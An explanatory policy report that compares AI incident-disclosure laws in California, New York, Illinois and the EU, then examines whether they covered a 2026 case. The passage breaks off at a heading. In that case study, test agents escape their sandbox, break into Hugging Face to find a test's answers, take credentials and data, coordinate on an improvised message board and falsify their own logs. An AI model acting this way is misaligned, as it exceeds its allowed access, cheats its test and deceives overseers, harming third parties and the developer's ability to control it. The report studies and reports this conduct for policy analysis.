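# Mandatory incident disclosure thresholds and graduated sanctions for AI developers

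## What is an AI incident, and why force developers to disclose one?

Mandatory incident disclosure legally requires companies that build AI models to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong with a model. Suppose a company that trains some of the world's most capable models is running its newest one on its own computers before release. The model gets past the limits its engineers set, takes over a piece of laboratory equipment and injures a technician. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives the company 15 days from discovering such an event to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute.

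Mandatory incident disclosure for AI developers is new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted such a requirement for general-purpose AI. California adopted one that September, and its law has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

### The basic terms

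An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI model causes harm or breaches a safeguard. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a model escapes its test environment but hurts nobody, the event is both an incident, because the model breached a safeguard, and a near miss, because it could have caused harm.

Definitions of an AI incident differ. Wei and Heim count near misses, as does the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that relies on voluntary submissions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only events that lead to harm, and the EU's AI Act does the same for the "serious incidents" that companies must report. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare these definitions and ask whether one model failing in the same way for thousands of users is one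 incident or thousands, which matters in practice to anyone filing a report.

A model is a trained network whose numerical parameters, called weights, turn inputs into outputs. A system is a working product that combines a model with the interface, tools and filters around it. The developer trains the model, and the deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, puts a system to use. One company can do both. Laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, usually define them by the amount of computation used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. The state's reporting duty applies even before a model is released, and a report must state whether the incident involved a model in internal use.

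### What the developer knows and the authority does not

A developer can read its own logs, question its engineers and rerun the model that misbehaved, but an authority can do none of this until it learns that something has gone wrong. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades the leading companies, credits developers with "unmatched knowledge of actual capabilities, near-term developments, and observed warning signs". This gap in knowledge is widest for models that no outsider has used. Governments' lack of information has weakened regulation before. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that early drafts of the EU's AI Act failed to address general-purpose models at all.

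Without a duty to report, news of incidents arrives late and by accident. Journalism, social media and lawsuits bring most of them to light, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a record of a closed-door meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. Public databases also miss events inside a laboratory that only insiders witnessed. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but all of them concerned tangible harms from systems already in use.

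Developers do not see everything either. The London participants noted that deployers observe real-world effects that developers never learn about, and that confidentiality clauses often stop the two from sharing information. Automated monitoring also misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A duty that binds only developers therefore captures only some of the relevant information, which is one reason to accept reports from others as well. California lets members of the public report incidents but requires only developers to do so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that this division is typical of other industries.

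Because of this gap, legislators who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for proof may wait too long. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease this "evidence dilemma". The law leaves risk management largely to the companies, which have much of the expertise, and requires them to produce evidence that government can check.

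### Three aims that pull apart

A reporting duty can provide early warning, help companies learn from one another's failures, or help hold a company to account. Legislators tend to want a single form to serve all three purposes, though each favours a different form.

For early warning, speed matters more than completeness. A first report can be a few lines on what happened, when, and whether it is still going on, provided it reaches somebody who can act. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a model with new biological or cyber capabilities, for which national-security experts in government could call for further tests. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for grave incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and the results of the investigation later. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents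 to 15 days for the mildest.

Learning from incidents requires many candid reports. Most of the useful material lies in events that hurt nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A scheme that collects only reports of injuries misses nearly all of this material. But people rarely volunteer their mistakes to someone who can fine them. American aviation addressed this problem by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator, with certain exceptions, cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

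Accountability requires nearly the opposite: a named company, facts that would stand up in a dispute, and a recipient with the power to punish. Some evidence supports this kind of reporting. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that consumers' identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to the state's attorney general, perhaps because the companies took more care. That is encouraging, but identity theft has a victim who notices and complains, while many AI incidents and all near misses do not.

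Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to dams, and found that schemes meant to serve both learning and accountability are rare in practice. They suggest that anyone who wants both consider building separate schemes. The choice is still open in AI, where Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on whether a report should explain the causes of an incident or only flag it for investigation. California's legislature said it required reporting to get early warning, but three of the four kinds of event it listed require harm to have already happened.

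The aim is one of seven choices that Wei and Heim identify in the design of any reporting scheme.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, or accountability for harm |
| Who submits and who receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, outside experts, government bodies |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, actual harm |
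| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

### Telling an authority, telling rivals, telling the public

"Disclosure" covers three acts that the law can treat differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, distinguished two of them in its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority within a fixed time after the event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments, meant to prevent incidents. The Forum runs such an exchange for vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and takes no part in mandatory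 reporting. It warns governments against rules that would accidentally make sharing trigger a reporting duty. This concern is reasonable, because companies would warn competitors less often if they feared that each warning would require a formal filing.

Kolt and colleagues would give details of how a company trains its models only to government, because those details are commercially sensitive. Descriptions of harms and near misses would also go to other developers and independent experts. Developers would receive these descriptions only if they contributed reports of their own, so that none could learn from others' failures while hiding its own.

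The public generally receives the least information. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, on the grounds that they could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must instead give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Such secrecy makes companies more willing to be frank, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the authority acted on the reports.

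### Two separate wrongs, and three more terms

Causing an incident and failing to report one are different wrongs. If skilled thieves steal a model's weights from a careful developer and use them in an attack that injures people, the developer may bear no blame for the theft, but it still breaks the reporting duty if it says nothing for two months. A careless developer that reports its own blunder on the second day has met the duty, though it may still owe damages for the blunder. SB 53 provides a civil penalty for large developers that fail to report, and leaves all duties and remedies under other laws in place. Keeping the two wrongs separate matters for incentives, because a company deciding whether to report will weigh the penalty for silence against everything a report might expose.

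A threshold is the level of severity at which a developer must report an event to the authority. SB 53 calls the events developers must report "critical safety incidents." According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments made during the bill's passage narrowed some categories of these incidents to events that result in harm. The theft in the example above counts because people were hurt. It would not have qualified if the thieves had copied the weights and done nothing with them.

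Graduated sanctions are penalties that start mild and get heavier if a violation is repeated, concealed or serious. A company might receive a warning for its first late report, but a deliberate cover-up might lead to a heavy fine or limits on what it may release.

Regulatory capture happens when an authority comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, because an agency that depends on a few companies for information and expertise can gradually adopt their views. Wei and Heim raise this concern about copying aviation, where the voluntary programmes rest on a very close relationship between regulator and industry.

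### The case against compulsion, and the reply

The most obvious objection to mandatory disclosure is the work it requires. Companies must investigate incidents and write reports, and government staff must read them. If the threshold is too low, trivial reports make the serious ones hard to find. Reporting requirements also accumulate. In a 2023 count that Wei and Heim cite, the US government found that 22 federal agencies had at least 45 requirements between them to report cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates.

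A subtler worry is that lawyers will take over the reporting if disclosure is mandatory. Engineers stop writing freely once a report can serve as evidence. When American carmakers faced unclear duties to turn over documents about safety defects, they denied that the defects existed, and one later recalled cars for the same problem the regulator had identified. Wei and Heim note that firms that fear litigation may also deliberately keep fewer records. That would be the worst result, because developers would then learn less from their own failures than they did before the law.

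The Frontier Model Forum adds that short deadlines can leave no time for proper analysis, and that a reporting mandate does not replace the ability to respond to incidents. The Future Society argues that reporting rules without enforcement get incidents documented faster but don't prevent them.

Much of this argument is against badly designed disclosure duties, such as those that are vague, duplicate other duties, or produce reports nobody reads. Clear thresholds would address a good part of it. The fear of litigation is harder to address because it would remain even under a well-drafted duty. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise to reduce or waive punishment for incidents that developers report in time.

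The reply to the objectors is that voluntary disclosure depends on goodwill, which varies between companies. When the American railway regulator copied aviation's widely cited voluntary scheme, again with NASA in charge, 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. AI looks more like the railways than like aviation. Wei and Heim mention the intense competition between developers, their reluctance to share technical details, and the near absence of labour unions, which help to run some aviation programmes. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) argues more generally that, without mandates or incentives, organisations have little motivation to tell outsiders about their failures.

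The companies' own record also supports mandatory disclosure. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Several of them did regularly publish accounts of criminals and foreign agents they had caught misusing their products. Those accounts are useful, but they are weak evidence that a company would report its own failures. By July 2026, according to the Institute's later index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models neared certain danger thresholds. OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, and asked California to strengthen it only after OpenAI's own models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026), an incident the law did not cover (Pho, 2026).

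Mandates do at least produce reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database come from device manufacturers, which are required to file them. The Future Society recommends mandatory reporting for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early signs of trouble. This seems the sensible reading of the evidence from other industries, although it leaves open where "severe" begins and assumes that companies will use the voluntary channels.

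Most governments have not gone that far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, examined 105 entries on serious incident reporting. It found a provision requiring or recommending some form of report in 27 of them and confirmed that the other 78 had none.

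## What must developers report today, to whom and how fast?

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to report AI incidents. California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union imposes two reporting duties. One covers the developers of the largest general models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The other covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and will have little practical effect before December 2027.

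The states define a reportable incident in almost identical words, and in most cases an incident is reportable only if somebody has already been hurt. The European rules cover more kinds of harm, including the theft of model weights even if nobody uses them, but are weaker on models that a company has not yet released.

### Who must report in California

A developer comes under SB 53 as soon as it begins training a model that will pass 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company can cross the threshold by further training a model it already has. A developer that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" with additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Developers of both sizes must report incidents.

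Whether an incident must be reported depends on the model involved as well as the company. In the statute that AGORA reproduces, a frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold. A leading laboratory would therefore not have to report to the state if one of its smaller models injured someone.

### California's four kinds of incident

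A "critical safety incident" is any of these events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

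The statute defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

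These definitions set uneven thresholds. "Bodily injury" has no minimum severity, so a model that escapes its developer's control and breaks one person's finger has caused a critical safety incident. If the model instead destroys $900 million of property and hurts nobody, then on a literal reading the developer doesn't have to report it, because the damage is below $1 billion, unless the model also deceived the developer.

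Deception is the only ground for reporting that does not require harm, but it has several conditions. The model must have deceived its own developer, so lying to a customer or another company does not qualify. The developer must also judge that the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 gives no test for that. It also does not define "loss of control".

### What a Californian report contains

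The developer must notify the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The law doesn't designate a single office for these urgent notices, so the developer has to work out under pressure who has jurisdiction.

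The report is short. The state's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It need not cover causes or remedies. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

The Office must review what developers send in but has no deadline for doing so. The Office or the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

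### How legislators narrowed the law

SB 53 started out wider. It followed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, after which Newsom convened the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 was meant to carry out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the concessions that legislators then made to the bill's opponents. Besides limiting some categories of incident to events that cause harm, they made these changes that bear on reporting:

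- Models below the compute threshold dropped out of the bill.
- The revenue line for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The Attorney General lost a proposed power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.
- Risk assessments of models in internal use became confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services instead of public documents.

The analysis does not specify which categories legislators limited to actual harm. The most likely are unauthorised access to weights and loss of control, since the enacted definition of each requires death or bodily injury. After the amendments, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were still listed as opponents of the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

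In place of the Attorney General's power, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The list omits "critical safety incident", so the annual review could lead to changes in which developers must report without covering which incidents they must report.

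### New York kept the short deadline and lost the wide definition

New York's legislature first passed a much broader duty in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Developers would have had to report "safety incidents", which included events that only suggested a model could cause critical harm, even if no one was injured. The law firm Jones Walker's list of such events includes the theft or escape of model weights, the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and the unauthorised use of a frontier model. A model acting without a user's request could also qualify, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*.

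Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to replace most of this with California's language, including the 15-day deadline and a duty to report that began only once an incident had definitely occurred. City & State New York (2025) reported that legislators won a 72-hour deadline and a duty that begins when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened, in exchange for agreeing to rewrite much of the law the following year. Hochul signed that rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

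The New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four kinds of incident and its compute and revenue thresholds. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The form requires the same four facts as California's.

The two states' deadlines differ mainly in when the clock starts. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever comes first. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company finds strong evidence in its logs that a model escaped its control and injured a technician, and that its investigators confirm this on 20 March. New York's deadline is 4 March. In California, a company that treats the confirmation as its "discovery" could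 wait until 4 April. A stricter reading of California's SB 53 would start the clock when the company finds the evidence in its logs, making the report due on 16 March, but the statute does not define discovery. Under the looser reading, a slow investigation also postpones the deadline, so the starting point can matter more than the number of days allowed.

New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Ordinary reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. That office may share them with other public bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General.

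The new office can also write rules. For example, it may consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident, which could fill one of the gaps in California's form without a new statute. The office would find it harder to restore the list of incidents that legislators gave up, because the Act itself defines "critical safety incident."

### Illinois sends each report to two bodies

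The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in 2026, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to MeriTalk SLG, citing the governor's office. The act uses the same four kinds of incident and the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and New York.

A developer in Illinois must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. The report must go to both the Attorney General, who can sue the developer, and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which responds to emergencies. Both must review it. In California and New York, the Attorney General may see a report only if the receiving office passes it on.

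The Act also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require this. The audit covers the section of the Act on safety frameworks and public disclosures. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the Act doesn't expressly require the auditor to check whether a company reported everything it should have. However, the auditor does check whether the company complies with its own safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

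### The European duty for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and separately regulates the general models that many systems run on. Article 73 is one of the rules on use and applies to providers, the companies that put a "high-risk" AI system on the EU market under their own name. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

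Providers must report any "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms. The law firm OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists these as death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. OlarteMoure also includes events that "may cause" such harm, which goes further than the Act's wording. A hiring system that unlawfully rejects disabled applicants could produce a serious incident in Europe but would fall far short of the reporting thresholds in the three American states.

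The deadlines depend on the harm, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out:

- The provider has two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or amounts to a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.
- It has ten days if somebody has died.
- It has 15 days in all other cases.

These are maximum periods, and the provider must report sooner if it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Where applicable, the period starts when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, even if the provider is not. For example, a company's reporting period could start when a hospital that bought its system learns of an incident. The provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later.

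After a report, Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes of the incident. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The reporting sections of the three state laws contain neither a rule on preserving evidence nor a deadline for the authority to act.

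Developers normally report to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator of product safety, in the country where the incident occurred. That authority must notify the European Commission immediately. To limit duplication, the Act requires less reporting where other EU laws already require equivalent reports. Banks, for example, already report major technology failures under a separate financial law. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, they must file a further report about an AI system only when an incident affects fundamental rights, as with discriminatory loan decisions.

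### Delay and a change of recipient

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended Article 113 to postpone the core rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The postponement does not mention Article 73, which is in a different chapter, so the reporting duty seems to have formally begun on schedule. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. Article 73 will therefore probably apply to few systems until December 2027.

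The Commission also missed the Act's 2 August 2025 deadline for issuing the guidance. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* invited comments on a draft until 7 November 2025, and the Commission appears not to have published a final version since. The draft form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date the company detected it and the date the company realised that it had to report it. These dates let an authority see at which stage a late report was delayed, whereas California's form requires only the date of the incident.

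The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Under the new Article 75(1a), a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI. The same applies to systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. A frontier developer that sells its own hiring tool across Europe would therefore report to the AI Office instead of to authorities in up to 27 countries. National authorities still receive reports on some systems, including those for critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts.

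### The European duty for the largest models

Frontier developers face a more immediate duty under Article 55(1)(c). It applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which generally means models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, and to national authorities "as appropriate". The Omnibus did not delay this duty, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes.

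The Article sets no deadline in days and requires only that developers report "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Measures 9.1 to 9.4 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI give the details. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show that it meets the Act by other adequate means.

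Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, summarise the Code's deadlines for a first report:

- Signatories have two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights out of the company.
- They have ten days for a death.
- They have 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

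The Code's five-day rule covers the theft of weights even if the thieves never use them, but the state laws do not. Its two-day rule covers a power cut that a model causes without injuring anyone, while the states would require no report unless the damage passed $1 billion. New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline for reporting deaths, three days compared with the Code's ten. The Code may allow more time for deaths because tracing a death to a model takes time, whereas an infrastructure failure spreads while officials wait.

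Signatories to the Code must also report far more information than any state requires. They must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause, report any patterns they found while monitoring the model after release, and list the corrective measures they have taken or recommend. Until the incident is resolved, they must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. They must keep the records for at least five years and tell the businesses and people who use their models how to report incidents themselves.

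On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a separate template for these reports, which follows the Code's list of contents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has also said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but it does not rule out penalties for what the report reveals.

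### Models in internal use

Developers often use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. The New York and Illinois laws follow California's in covering this period. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the office that receives the summaries to agree to it.

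European law is less clear. Article 73 applies to systems already on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company whose unreleased research model injures a technician would therefore have to report the injury to California but might not have to report it to the AI Office. The exclusion does not clearly cover a model that the developer both sells and uses in-house, and the Code's security commitments extend to models still in development. Even so, a developer would have a stronger argument under EU law than under California law for not reporting an incident with an unreleased model.

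### Proposals for a federal rule

Two bills in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 and the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, are part of a wider debate over whether national rules should supplement or replace state rules. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would turn the three states' shared template into a single federal framework and override other state law. More states may act in the meantime. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those converging on similar rules, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

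The three states have already planned for a federal reporting rule. Each allows its authority to designate a federal law or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer can then satisfy the state by following the federal version. California would accept a federal rule even if the state gets no reports under it. New York would require a copy of every federal report at the same time it goes to the federal government. Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

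The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects that, until Congress acts, many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. That is plausible for deadlines, since a company that can report within 72 hours in New York can do so in California, but less so for definitions of a reportable incident. A developer that must tell Brussels about stolen weights under the European Code has little reason to tell California too if the theft has hurt nobody.

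### The rules compared

| Rule | Status | Events a developer must report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Death or injury from unauthorised access to weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model's deception of its developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate police or safety authority if danger is imminent |
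| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office within the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate police or safety authority if danger is imminent |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; an appropriate police or safety authority if danger is imminent |
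| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Little practical effect before 2 December 2027 | Death or serious harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure or widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for most systems built on the provider's own general model |
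| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c), with the Code of Practice (largest general models) | Enforceable since August 2026 | Similar harms to Article 73, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 days for a cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

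## Did those rules cover the AI break-ins of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report this. The EU's AI Act probably did, but only if read broadly. Even then, the requirement may have applied only because OpenAI had released one of the models involved two days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

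OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office about the break-in. It did not tell the AI Office about a May incident at RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

### How the Hugging Face break-in came out

An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was testing many agents' hacking skill, with reduced safeguards, on computers it meant to keep off the internet. The agents got online and looked for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*,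 which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, stopped it on its own, and published an account on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Someone had already alerted the FBI by the time OpenAI noticed, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

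According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems on 19 July. Its investigators linked that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. The California Attorney General, however, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. California's reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a dispute like this could decide whether a report was late.

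KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. These included the AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

In a 28 July update to the first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used accounts on four other online services, and that it had never intended to release the more capable of the models involved. It also said it had found no other activity as severe or as large. The RubyGems and Australian incidents had already happened by then but came to light later.

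On 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that in late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission. It also disclosed that the agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate review the same day. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and the reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or investigation had worked, so they could not determine what OpenAI knew in May and June or how it responded.

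### California's four categories

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The law's text mostly supports Snow, although one of its four categories could arguably cover the break-in.

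*Unauthorised access to weights* counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's account describes no theft of a frontier model's weights, and there are no reports of injuries.

*Harm from a catastrophic risk.* The agents' conduct fits the statute's description, but the harm was too small. The Institute for Law & AI reads the statute as requiring the harm itself to reach 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Access to five datasets and the cost of securing some servers fall far short of that.

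In ordinary language, *loss of control* describes the event best, since hundreds of agents attacked a company that OpenAI had never told them to attack. But the statute again covers it only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the same agents had disabled a hospital's computers and that had killed one patient, OpenAI would have had to report it.

The category for deception of the developer requires no injury, and some of the agents did fake parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes deception only during a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and would have had trouble arguing that the test was also meant to make agents falsify their records. KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but this overstates the exclusion.

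The harder condition is that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and said it proved that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. A state lawyer could quote that as an admission that the risk had risen. OpenAI could answer that the agents were cheating on a test, which is far less serious than killing 50 people. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that a developer cannot make this judgement with confidence. A developer in doubt can therefore stay silent without clearly breaking the law.

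SB 53 also may not have covered the main model, because the Institute says public data does not show whether it passed the law's compute threshold. OpenAI says only that this internal model was "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that also took part. If the internal model fell below the threshold, SB 53 required no report on its actions.

The state might have learned something from the summaries that large developers must send the Office about the risks of using their models internally. But the Institute for Law & AI points out that developers only have to summarise the assessments they choose to carry out, so a company that examines its internal models less closely has less to send.

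Because New York and Illinois copied the four categories, a similar break-in in 2027 would probably go unreported in all three states. New York's abandoned first definition would probably have covered the event as a critical failure of technical controls. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it too. He had a stake in that claim as the bill's author and as a candidate for Congress at the time.

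### Europe's definition and the meaning of "property"

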